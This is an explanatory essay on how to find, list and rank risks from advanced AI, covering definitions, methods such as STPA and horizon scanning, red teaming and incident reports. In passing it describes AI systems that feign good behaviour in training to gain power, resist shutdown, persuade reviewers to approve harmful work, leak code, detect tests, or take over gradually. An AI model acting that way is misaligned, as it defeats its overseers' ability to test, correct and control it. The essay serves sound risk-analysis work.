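# Finding unforeseen risks from advanced AI and weighing them when setting priorities

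## What is being listed, and what a list can miss

Risk identification is the step in risk management where people list what could go wrong, before they estimate how likely or how bad each item is. Governments, AI companies, foundations and research groups all do some version of this for advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo people across most intellectual work. They then rank the dangers and divide money and staff accordingly.

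A priority list can rank only the risks that someone has written down. A foundation that carefully compares ten risks may give the tenth a small grant, but it will give nothing to an eleventh that nobody listed, however serious, and the finished ranking will not show the omission. Lists of AI risks usually have such gaps. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that companies building artificial general intelligence could borrow from other safety-critical industries, warns that any single typology will most likely miss some risks and advises companies not to rely on just one. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which tries to merge the existing lists into one database, describes those lists as diverse and disparate, and notes that developers' plans for reducing risk may address relatively few of the risks.

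A list can miss a danger because nobody thought of it, or because the compilers defined their subject in a way that excluded it. The second problem is easier to overlook.

### Risk, existential risk and grand challenge

The EU AI Act, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) splits severity into scope (how many people are harmed) and intensity (how badly each of them is harmed). The probability is a degree of belief, given what people know at the time. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time because the people involved could not rule it out. So what belongs on a list of risks depends partly on what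 its compilers know, and the list should change as they learn more.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, as would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Some terrible outcomes do not qualify. Ord excludes new dark ages, and Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons because humanity could eventually recover from it.

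MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, work with a wider concept. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and they call the most important developments of such a period grand challenges. A development qualifies if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future (its value averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) by at least one part in a thousand. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction at the bottom to a civilisation at the top in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. If E₁ and E₂ are the expected values under two ways of handling the development, the condition is:

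|E₁ − E₂| ≥ 0.001 × (V_best − V_extinction)

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three ways in which this concept is broader than existential risk. It includes effects that are not drastic, such as those of a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. It is also defined by how likely outcomes are, whereas existential risk is defined by whether they are possible. Under a stable world dictatorship, for example, a successful revolution might remain possible but very unlikely, so humanity would literally keep its potential while losing most of its expected value. Finally, the concept does not assume that the long-term future matters, because someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

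A difference of one part in a thousand is a more demanding threshold than it looks. If value is proportional to resources, the future would otherwise be close to the best possible, and the regime that seizes 1% of resources wastes them all, then good handling must cut the probability of the seizure by ten percentage points to meet the threshold. Some existential risks don't meet it. Bostrom gives an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, which is a 0.02% chance per century. Even if every such impact killed everyone and preparation could prevent them all, preparation over a century would make only a fifth of the required difference.

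*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case that shows how much the definition matters. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If V is the value of a future without the government, refusing it gives an expected value of 0.99V and forming it gives 0.95V. A list of existential risks would include the bioweapons but not the harm from the government, because a 5% loss does not destroy humanity's potential. Anyone who works from that list alone will choose the government, which is the worse option. A list of grand challenges would include both, since a 5% loss passes the threshold as long as the future would otherwise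 be worth at least 2% of the difference in value between extinction and the best outcome.

Bostrom has defended the narrower concept by arguing that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If so, almost all that matters is which group the future ends up in, and a list of existential risks omits little of importance. One reason to expect this split is that any sufficiently good civilisation might converge over time on something near the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of a society ruled by an immortal dictator, who could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Such a society could turn out almost anywhere on the scale of value. The paper adds that several groups may divide the future's resources among them, which would also produce intermediate outcomes. The question remains open, but a compiler who is unsure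 should probably start from the wider definition, because unimportant entries can be removed later, but nobody will assess risks that the definition excludes.

### Four kinds of omission

Even with the definition settled, a list can omit things that fit it. Safety researchers in the oil industry have sorted such omissions by who knew about the missing event. Offshore Norge's *black swans*, a Norwegian industry report on surprising events with serious consequences, separates events unknown to everyone, events that other people knew about but the assessment left out, and events that the analysts considered but dismissed as too improbable. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) treats these types separately because they require different types of measures. For a list of AI risks, the last two types count as one kind of omission, the unlisted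 risk, because somebody had already described the event in both cases. Risks that nobody has yet described are unforeseen, and they divide into three more kinds: those that already exist, those that depend on a future invention, and those that depend on a future change in ideas.

A gap in a list of risks is easiest to fix when the compilers overlooked a risk that other people knew about. Offshore Norge gives the example of a man called John who drinks every day from a container that normally holds water, until one day the liquid is poisonous. This surprises him, though others could have told him that such things happen. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* mentions a 2018 work that lists weaponization as the only catastrophic risk from AI, although Bostrom had described a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind in a 2002 paper. Compilers can fix such omissions with little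 effort by reading other people's lists and asking specialists from neighbouring fields.

A list can also miss a risk because its compilers knew of it and wrongly ruled it out, in which case more reading will not help. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) uses roulette to distinguish this mistake from never having thought of the risk. American wheels have a pocket numbered 00 and European wheels do not. A player who has never heard of American wheels does not imagine 00 at all. A player who knows both kinds, but mistakes an American wheel for a European one, rules 00 out. Both are surprised if the ball lands there, but the second player could have avoided her mistake by checking the wheel. Europeans made the second kind of mistake about black swans, which they had treated as a proverbial impossibility since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition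 found some in Western Australia. Compilers who drop an entry should therefore record why, so that someone else can test the reason.

Some dangers are already possible but nobody has recognised them. According to Offshore Norge, the accepted view until about 1960 was that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments supported this. But those experiments had used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open if the cloud exceeds a critical diameter, which differs from gas to gas.

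Language models offer a recent parallel. Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples. By 2023, researchers had found that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task leads to misbehaviour across a much wider range of subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and that its cause is still unresolved. Presumably people could have produced it in earlier models before anyone had named it. Reading can't reveal a risk that nobody has written about, so finding one like this requires experiments on existing systems. The gas trials also show that a small test can give false comfort about large quantities.

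Experiments on existing systems are of little use against a risk that depends on technology nobody has invented. The EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk*, a short wiki entry, notes that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, other nuclear scientists still dismissed the idea of ever getting energy from the atom. The first bombs followed just over a decade later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a rapid burst of progress may consist mostly of technologies nobody has yet imagined. People can still shorten the delay between an invention and its entry on the list by watching for early results like Szilard's and revising the list more often when research speeds up. They can also take general measures, such as improving collective decision-making, that reduce many risks at once without requiring anyone to know which one will arrive.

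A conceptual advance can change the list without any change in technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse name consciousness, ethics and decision theory among the subjects people do not yet fully understand, and they think breakthroughs could overturn how people see the other challenges. If a theory of consciousness showed that some AI systems can suffer, it would affect an entry on the treatment of digital minds. It would also affect the entry on AI takeover, since concern for these systems' welfare could rule out some methods of controlling them, and granting them more freedom could make a takeover easier. A smaller example is the dispute over whether nearly all futures are either very good or very bad, which bears on whether a 5% loss deserves an entry.

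Research in philosophy and basic science directly addresses omissions of this kind, but slowly. In the meantime, compilers can note which assumptions each entry rests on, and decision-makers can avoid irreversible commitments. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even after a new idea is found, inertia and vested interests will keep society from taking it seriously.

A risk can move from one of these kinds to another. Once a researcher publishes a description of an unforeseen risk, the risk becomes merely unlisted for everyone who has not read the paper. Offshore Norge makes this point by asking for whom an event that people call unthinkable is unthinkable.

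### The catch-all and the grain of a list

Some gaps will remain whatever the compilers do. Bostrom therefore included an entry called "Something unforeseen" in his list of sudden extinction scenarios. He ordered the list roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion, and put this entry seventh, behind accidents with nanotechnology and ahead of physics disasters, natural disease and asteroids. A catch-all entry like this, which stands for everything not listed, makes the list exhaustive. People can give it a probability and a rank like any other entry, but they can't learn from it what to test or whom to ask.

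Bostrom reserved his catch-all entry for unforeseen risks. He had considered supervolcanoes and supernovae but left them out as too unlikely, so they are in neither the list nor the catch-all. To make a list exhaustive, a catch-all has to include every unlisted risk, whether or not it was foreseen. Its probability should then fall whenever a compiler adds an entry from someone else's list, even though the world is no safer.

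What counts as missing from a list also depends on how finely the list divides its subject. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* has a category called "Control" for AI that acts against human interests, whether through misalignment, loss of control or "rogue AI". Emergent misalignment fits in that category, so a list this broad would have covered it even before researchers described it, but a list with one entry per mechanism would not have.

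The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico was likewise a foreseeable type of event. Offshore Norge observes that a blowout is an obvious event for any risk analysis of drilling. But probably nobody had listed this particular combination of failures: people misjudged the pressure tests and overlooked signs of fluid entering the well, the diverter could not divert the gas, and a cutting valve failed to seal the well.

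A coarse list is easy to make complete. The single entry "AI causes harm" covers every harm from AI but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A finer list gives more guidance and exposes more gaps, but it is longer, and the number of possible combinations of failures soon becomes too large to write out. It is sensible to stop dividing an entry when the resulting entries would call for the same action. Anyone who claims that a list is complete should say how finely it divides the risks, because the claim means little without that information.

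These dependencies set the order of the work. Compilers first decide what counts as a risk and how finely to divide risks, then draw up a list from what others have already described. Next, they search for risks that are on no existing list and measure how much is still missing, using the failures of past lists to check their confidence. They can assign a probability to the catch-all only after this step, because it covers whatever the list leaves out. Once they have that probability, they can rank the known risks and divide effort among further search, general measures, and specific measures that each reduce one listed risk.

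## Drawing up the list

The simplest way to list risks is to gather experts and ask them what could go wrong. AI companies seem to rely largely on this. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe a systematic method for finding hazards. Engineers in other industries have such methods, which replace the one open question with many narrower ones. The methods differ mainly in their starting point, which largely determines what they can find. A method can start from a trend, a harm, the lines of control around a system, the system's own properties, or a set of abstract dimensions.

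### Forward from a trend

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by estimating how much AI could speed up research. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. In their simple model, a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century of technological progress in ten years. They raise the required increase to ten thousandfold because physical experiments and equipment will hold some fields back. They project a ten-billion-fold to hundred-trillion-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so the increase would still exceed ten thousandfold even if the projections were far too high.

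MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how such a pace would affect decisions. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Since people would not speed up, they also suggest imagining that the century passes at its normal pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

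They apply the same compression to the coming century and look for developments that would force important, hard-to-reverse decisions. They group these developments under ten headings.

| Heading | A decision it could force |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | How to test systems that may behave well in training in order to gain power later |
| Highly destructive technologies | How to limit nuclear arsenals once industry can build many times more warheads |
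| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Whether to allow automated armies, which would free a ruler from needing human supporters |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Whether states may sign treaties that machines enforce indefinitely, even if both sides come to regret them |
| AI agents and digital minds | Whether AI systems should have votes, when a system could copy itself to get more of them |
| Space governance | Who may claim the resources of asteroids, moons and eventually other stars |
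| New competitive pressures | How to stop countries that cut corners on safety from pulling ahead |
| Epistemic disruption | How to spread AI fact-checking and forecasting before AI persuasion damages public reasoning |
| Abundance | How to share an enormous rise in income |
| Unknown unknowns | None that anyone can yet state |

The ninth heading is an opportunity, and several of the others contain opportunities too, such as AI diplomats that broker agreements between rivals. Opportunities belong on the list because a grand challenge is defined by how much difference good handling makes, and failing to obtain a benefit can reduce expected value as much as failing to prevent a harm.

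This method is weakest at the step from the trend to the headings. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no rule for that step, and other people could draw a different set of ten from the same thought experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the century's major challenges would have missed many of them.

A scenario matrix makes the step a little more disciplined by requiring a group to think about futures it does not expect. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* describes a version in which the group picks the two most important driving forces, gives each two values, and discusses the risks created by the four resulting scenarios. An energy company might combine a favourable or unfavourable gas supply with an interventionist or hands-off government. For AI, the forces might be the pace of technical progress and the strength of regulation. The method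 offers no guidance on which forces to choose, and there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true, so they are better used as prompts for discussion than as forecasts.

### Backward from a harm

The fishbone method works in the opposite direction, from an event back to its causes. A group writes an undesired event at the head of a diagram and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people, environment and management. Within each category, the group asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. If the event is an aircraft tyre failure, the equipment bone might lead to mismatched tyres, and then to a mechanic who replaced one old tyre with a newer version. Finally, the group checks the diagram for gaps and decides which causes matter most.

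*Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests applying this method to tests of dangerous AI models. For example, the undesired event might be that a model avoids being shut down during a test. One bone would cover the model's abilities. Another would cover the researchers, because the model might persuade them not to shut it down. A third would cover the testing procedure, which might leave the model unwatched during shift changes. The exercise takes little time or money and identifies causes that someone can act on.

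A fishbone diagram works badly when causes affect each other. For example, one company might shorten its safety tests to catch up with a rival, which then shortens its own. The diagram can show "competition" and "too little testing" as causes of an accident, but it can't show that each makes the other worse. The paper therefore describes the method as unsuitable for competitive dynamics. The diagram also leaves out any cause that falls outside the categories people drew, and when they have already thought about a subject for years, asking "why?" may only rearrange what they know.

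A more basic limit is that the group has to name the harm before it begins, so working backward mostly finds causes of harms already on the list and rarely adds a new harm.

### From the lines of control

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, also works backward, but it handles interactions better. Safety engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a process, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

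The analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and for the feedback that comes back. They then go through the commands one at a time and ask whether each could cause a hazard in any of four ways. For a command to shut down an AI system, these would be:

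- nobody gives the command when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when there is no need, and this does harm;
- somebody gives it too late, or in the wrong order;
- the shutdown lasts too long or ends too soon.

In the last stage they write loss scenarios, which are accounts of how each unsafe command could come about.

Mylius applies this to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for internal research and wants to prevent it from leaking the company's code. The analysis covers at least 24 commands, which means at least 96 questions. One answer is that staff might shut the system down too late because they are under pressure to finish research tasks, a conflict of priorities that the designers of the shutdown procedure had not foreseen. In another scenario, a human reviewer approves harmful work because the agent has persuaded the reviewer that the work is safe. This can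 happen only if the agent's arguments can reach the reviewer and the reviewer is open to persuasion.

A brainstormed list might include "the agent leaks code" and "reviewers make mistakes", but it could easily miss these combinations of technical and human causes. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The demonstration does not measure how many, because nobody brainstormed the same case for comparison. Mylius recommends that companies run that trial. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes and how much it helps comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied it to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have led to fixes preventing at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but service failures are common and well recorded, unlike the catastrophes that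 concern people who rank AI risks.

STPA also depends heavily on what analysts put into it. Mylius takes 18 hazards from an existing threat model and follows only one in detail. The analysis will miss any danger outside the diagram. Analysts can widen the diagram to include regulators or suppliers of computing power, as Mylius suggests, but they can only draw the controllers they know about. The method is therefore most useful for breaking down an entry such as "loss of control" for a particular deployment.

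### From the system's properties

Such a detailed analysis can cover only a few threats. The framework in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is deliberately broader. It adapts a technique from nuclear power and aerospace, in which engineers estimate the probability and severity of chains of events that end in an accident.

The assessors describe an AI system by its capabilities (what it can do), its domain knowledge (what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security) and its affordances (what its configuration and surroundings allow, such as access to the internet). A fourth category, impact domains, covers the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm. The assessors examine each item in these categories, called an aspect, in several ways.

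People drawing up the list begin with one aspect of an AI system at a time. They imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while holding the other aspects fixed, which can reveal the level at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. The same method works for impact domains. For example, if a society's shared sources of knowledge weaken, existing AI systems may be able to exploit the weakness, so a list can need a new entry even when AI has not improved.

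The assessors also ask what happens if the system succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from unwanted successes, which standard tests for errors are not designed to detect. A mix of success and failure can also be dangerous, as when a system plans very well but does not understand the side effects of its plans.

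Finally, the assessors look at aspects in pairs. The number of combinations soon becomes a problem, since 50 aspects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Some dangers arise only when three aspects combine. Sophisticated attack planning, for example, might require logical reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network. For sets of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from threats that people have already catalogued or imagined, so the systematic part of the search stops at pairs.

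The result is a set of pathways from an aspect to a harm, which the assessors trace in both directions. The entries are arranged in five levels, from the four categories down to individual hazards. The top three levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the bottom two contain only examples, so assessors have to add their own, partly from existing collections such as the AI risk repository.

Companies could probably gain most from the questions about affordances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover affordances and the setting in which a model operates less systematically. But a method that starts from a particular AI system is unlikely to turn up the question of who may own an asteroid, so a compiler still needs to reason forward from broad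 trends to find it.

### From a grid of dimensions

Another way to find gaps is to classify the risks already on a list and look for combinations that none of them fills. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six commonly discussed risks along seven dimensions. Three of these are enough for a small grid:

- intent: whether someone or something means to cause the harm;
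- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both cause it;
- linearity: whether it follows a direct chain of causes or involves feedback loops and cascades.

Two values for intent, three for entity and two for linearity give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells. Chin marks a dimension "variable" when a risk is not tied to one value of it. The grid below puts each such risk in every cell it could occupy. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

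| | Humans | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, linear | CBRN; cyberattack | Cyberattack; sudden loss of control | Cyberattack |
| Intentional, non-linear | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* |
| Unintentional, linear | Environmental damage | Environmental damage; sudden loss of control | Environmental damage |
| Unintentional, non-linear | Gradual loss of control; geopolitical conflict | Gradual loss of control; geopolitical conflict | Gradual loss of control; geopolitical conflict |

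The three empty cells are all for deliberate harm that works through feedback or cascades. A cell may be empty because the combination is impossible, possible but unimportant, or something nobody thought of. To find out which, the compiler has to try to write an entry for each cell.

For humans acting alone, the candidate entry is "deliberately triggered cascades", based on one of Chin's historical cases. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a single large sell order set off selling by automated trading programs, and US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it in less than half an hour. That was an accident, but a hostile state might try to start such a cascade on purpose, in markets or wherever many automated systems react to each other.

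For AI acting alone, the cell describes a system that deliberately but gradually pursues power, with each gain making the next one easier. Chin's sudden loss of control is a rapid takeover, and gradual loss of control isn't planned by anyone, so neither quite fits. The candidate is "deliberate, gradual takeover by AI".

For humans and AI together, a government or company might use AI to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which economies grow faster and faster, with size E(t) = e^(t²). If a leader is one unit of time ahead of a follower on the same path, the ratio between them is

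e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, without doing anything to slow the follower. The candidate risk for the list is that a leader entrenches itself through compounding growth.

All three combinations seem possible, but they may not all matter enough to list. A market crash from which economies recover would fail the test for a grand challenge, so a compiler could reasonably leave out the first candidate, noting that it should return if somebody shows how a cascade could do permanent damage. The third passes easily. If permanent domination by one group would destroy half the value of a future otherwise close to the best possible, good handling has to reduce its probability by only 0.2 percentage points to pass. The second also belongs on the list, perhaps as a subdivision of AI takeover, because people would have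 to watch for it over years rather than weeks.

People had already foreseen all three of these risks. The third, for instance, falls under MacAskill and Moorhouse's heading on concentrated power. The grid was useful for finding risks missing from one list of six, but it worked by prompting somebody to remember or invent them.

The pattern of empty cells also changes easily with how risks are counted and classified. If a risk counts only when it has a definite value on all three dimensions, only CBRN remains and eleven cells are empty. Chin regards AI-enabled surveillance by authoritarian regimes as similar to CBRN on these dimensions, and therefore as linear, but someone who thinks that surveillance entrenches a regime through feedback would move it into one of the empty cells. Even a cell that contains a risk may be missing many others.

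The choice of dimensions matters just as much. Speed is not one of Chin's seven, although sudden and gradual loss of control obviously differ in it. Adding "fast" and "slow" would double the small grid to 24 cells. Using all seven of Chin's dimensions would give 192 cells, and with only six risks to place, nearly all the empty cells would be due to the size of the grid. It is better to choose a few dimensions that affect what people should do, and to repeat the exercise with different ones.

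### Why a complete partition says so little

A grid is exhaustive by logic alone if the values of each dimension cover every case. For example, every harm is either intentional or unintentional, so no future discovery can fall outside that division. The division is certain to be complete because it contains no information about the world. It would have been just as exhaustive in 1930, when, by Ord's account, scientists would have missed most of the existential risks that people discuss today.

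Michael Dickens, who writes about existential risk, tried to build a full taxonomy of existential risks, which could have shown whether the known risks cover all the possibilities. He gave up after about a dozen categories, which included extinction through molecules that disable the machinery inside cells and extinction through a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce. He could see many more categories at this level of detail, yet each was still too vague to explain where the danger would come from or to support an estimate of its probability. Molecules that disable cells, for example, could come from a weapon, a laboratory accident or an industrial by-product, and each would call for different precautions. Dickens concluded that a proper taxonomy would probably be too large to complete.

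A workable list therefore needs top-level headings that cover every risk, and it should be open about the examples under them being incomplete. One way to do this is to put a catch-all under every heading, such as "other highly destructive technologies", and another at the end of the whole list. Readers can then see that the named examples are not the only ones. Otherwise a neat taxonomy may mislead them, a danger that Ziosi and colleagues also mention.

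### Merging and splitting entries

Splitting a risk into several entries can change its rank even when nobody's beliefs have changed. Suppose a list gives AI takeover a probability of 6% and engineered pandemics 3%. If someone replaces the takeover entry with three mechanisms at 2% each, pandemics move to first place. The people drawing up the list can avoid this by comparing entries at the same level of detail, or by ranking possible actions by the total risk each would remove. They can also rank the list twice, once with broad entries and once with narrower ones, to check whether the top priority depends partly on how the risks were divided.

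Splitting an entry makes sense when its parts call for different actions, which favours separate entries for Chin's two kinds of loss of control. Most measures against a sudden takeover come before a system exists, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Gradual loss of control comes from useful systems that people want, so most of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts them and meeting the needs of people who lose their jobs. Aviation's standard classification of human mistakes similarly separates errors from violations, presumably because training helps with errors and enforcement with violations. Entries that call for the same actions, such as AI-written fraud by email and by text message, can be merged without losing anything.

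Compilers should apply any threshold for inclusion before splitting a development into separate entries. Suppose handling a development well is worth 0.2% of the future's value, enough to count as a grand challenge. If they divide it into four equal entries, each is worth 0.05%, and applying the threshold strictly would remove all four.

Overlap needs different treatment at different stages. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* notes that categories are usually meant to be mutually exclusive, while Wisakanto and colleagues allow them to overlap so that assessors can see interactions. Overlap helps during the search, because a danger that fits under two headings has two chances of being found. It does harm once probabilities enter, since

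P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If "war between great powers" has a probability of 4% and "catastrophic use of new weapons" has a probability of 3%, and the same scenarios account for 2 percentage points of each, the total is 5%, not 7%. The simplest remedy is to count each scenario under one main entry and cross-reference it from the others.

A cause that contributes to several risks on the list, such as competition between AI developers, should not be ranked alongside them. Part of the probability of a takeover or a war already comes from competition, so giving competition its own share of the total risk would count that part twice. The list can instead include it as a contributing cause, with measures that reduce competition credited under every risk they affect.

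An organisation should record all these decisions in its risk register, the document that lists the risks it has identified. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should include the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and a history of changes. That history should cover merges and splits as well as additions, so that when an entry drops in the ranking, a later reader can tell whether the risk has shrunk or someone has split the entry.

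## Searching for risks that are on no existing list

Structured hazard analysis and the other methods above start from something fixed, such as a trend, a harm or a control diagram, and tend to miss risks outside it. People can also search without deciding beforehand what they expect to find. They can pool early hints from many fields, let testers explore a model freely, study past accidents, or ask language models for ideas. All of these can produce more candidate risks than anyone has time to investigate, so searchers need a way to discard most of them. Occasionally they also have to decide whether to publish one.

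### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for weak signals, which are early signs of a development that few people have noticed. A rise in web searches about conjunctivitis, for example, might be the first sign of a new infectious disease, or it might mean nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes weak signals as inherently ambiguous, because nobody can know whether one was an early indicator until the trend has appeared or failed to appear.

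Conservation biologists have run global scans every year since 2009. Their procedure is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score ideas privately, hear each other's reasons and then score again. Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026), in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, describe one in detail:

1. Fourteen specialists spent about four months watching journals, policy documents, the news and their own professional contacts. Each then submitted three or four issues, which made 51 in all.
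2. Everyone privately gave each issue a different score out of 1,000, without knowing who had proposed it. Unfamiliar developments and those about to intensify sharply earned high scores, while familiar or unlikely ones earned low scores. The organisers turned the scores into ranks, added them up and kept 24 issues.
3. The group discussed each issue for ten minutes in an online meeting. Two people who had not proposed the issue acted as "cynics" and criticised it in depth, and the proposer never spoke first. The group also added one issue.
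4. Everyone privately scored the 25 issues again. The group took the top 12 and merged overlapping ones, which left ten.

One of the ten was fracking without water. South Africa had given up on fracking in the Karoo region because the gas reserves turned out to be small and water was scarce. Newer foam-based methods need little water and can extract even small reserves, so both reasons for dismissing the risk have weakened. A compiler who had recorded those reasons would have known to watch for methods that overcame them.

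Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, used a similar procedure to reduce 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. Some of the organisers worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Several of their refinements would suit a scan for AI risks. The organisers showed participants one topic framed at five levels of detail and asked for issues near the middle level, because broad topics tend to score well but are too vague to guide decisions. They also asked whether participants had heard of each issue, as a rough check on novelty.

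To stop people who use extreme scores from dominating the result, they standardised each score:

z = (score − that person's average score) / that person's standard deviation

If two people's scores both average 500, but the standard deviation is 50 for the first person and 200 for the second, a 600 from the first (z = 2) counts for more than a 700 from the second (z = 1).

Averaging can eliminate an idea that only one specialist understands. Wintle and colleagues therefore let participants rescue issues before the shortlist was final, and they rescued two.

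The best evidence on whether scans work comes from *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which checked what had become of the 15 topics in the 2009 global scan. Judging by the scientific literature and news media, 11 had at least moderate effects within a decade. Five of those, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, and six had moderate ones. Of the other four topics, one had little effect and three did not emerge.

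That is a good record for topics chosen partly because few people knew of them. But it doesn't show how many important developments the scan missed, or whether the rejected topics would have done just as well. Future scans could answer the second question with little extra work by tracking the rejected topics too, which in the South African scan would mean about 40 more.

*Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* criticises how people evaluate scans for invasive species. Organisers often count a scan as a success when someone later finds a listed species, but people look harder for species on the list. Many of these species were also already known to be invasive elsewhere, so predicting trouble from them took little foresight. Finding a listed species also doesn't show that the scan prevented any damage. To show that, organisers would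 have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the scan.

AI researchers could easily repeat these mistakes. If a scan lists deception by AI agents as an emerging risk, more people will test for it and more will find it, whether or not it has become more common. *Trouble on the horizon* adds that people often use "horizon scanning" to describe exercises that only collect or rank familiar concerns.

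### Testing without a target

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. Testers usually look for a particular misbehaviour, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. In open-ended red teaming, they look for harms, or routes to harm, that nobody has specified.

This kind of testing is rare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 standardised safety tests, only two of which look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Of the rest, 170 test for known risks with predetermined triggers, 33 look for behaviour that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand well, and five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers usually neglect.

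In one study, researchers had a language model write the tests, and some of the results showed inverse scaling, in which larger models behave worse than smaller ones. In another, researchers put several AI agents together and found herding, which testing a single agent could not have revealed.

Inventive tests can still be aimed at known risks. Some automated tools, for example, generate thousands of unusual prompts to get past a model's safeguards, but they are designed to find new ways to produce a harm that somebody has already named. The results may add mechanisms to a risk already on the list without adding a new risk. To find new risks, a company has to give testers time to investigate odd behaviour that no test was designed to detect, and someone with the relevant expertise then has to judge whether it could be dangerous.

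Even free exploration can find only what the model reveals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Some harms also depend on how millions of people use a system, which no laboratory can fully reproduce.

### Incident reports

Once people are using a system, its failures and misuses become another source of candidate risks. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 measures and rated the reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information as the most effective across various kinds of risk, with 70–91% agreement. This finding reflects expert opinion and doesn't show how many new risks such reporting has uncovered.

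Comparing incidents with existing lists can at least show where the lists put their emphasis. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 incidents, mostly known from news reports, with the risks in the AI risk repository and those that developers mention in their model documentation. Malicious use accounted for over 22% of the incidents, but only 17% of the repository's risks and 4% of those mentioned by developers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up the largest part of malicious use. Socioeconomic and environmental harms accounted for 4% of the incidents but 18% of the repository's risks.

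Incident counts are a poor guide to how serious risks are, so this doesn't mean that researchers should worry less about the economy. Rao and colleagues point out that slow, widespread harms take longer to appear and are harder to report as a single event. A catastrophe that has never happened is not in the database. Incident counts are still useful for finding common harms that experts find uninteresting or hard to anticipate.

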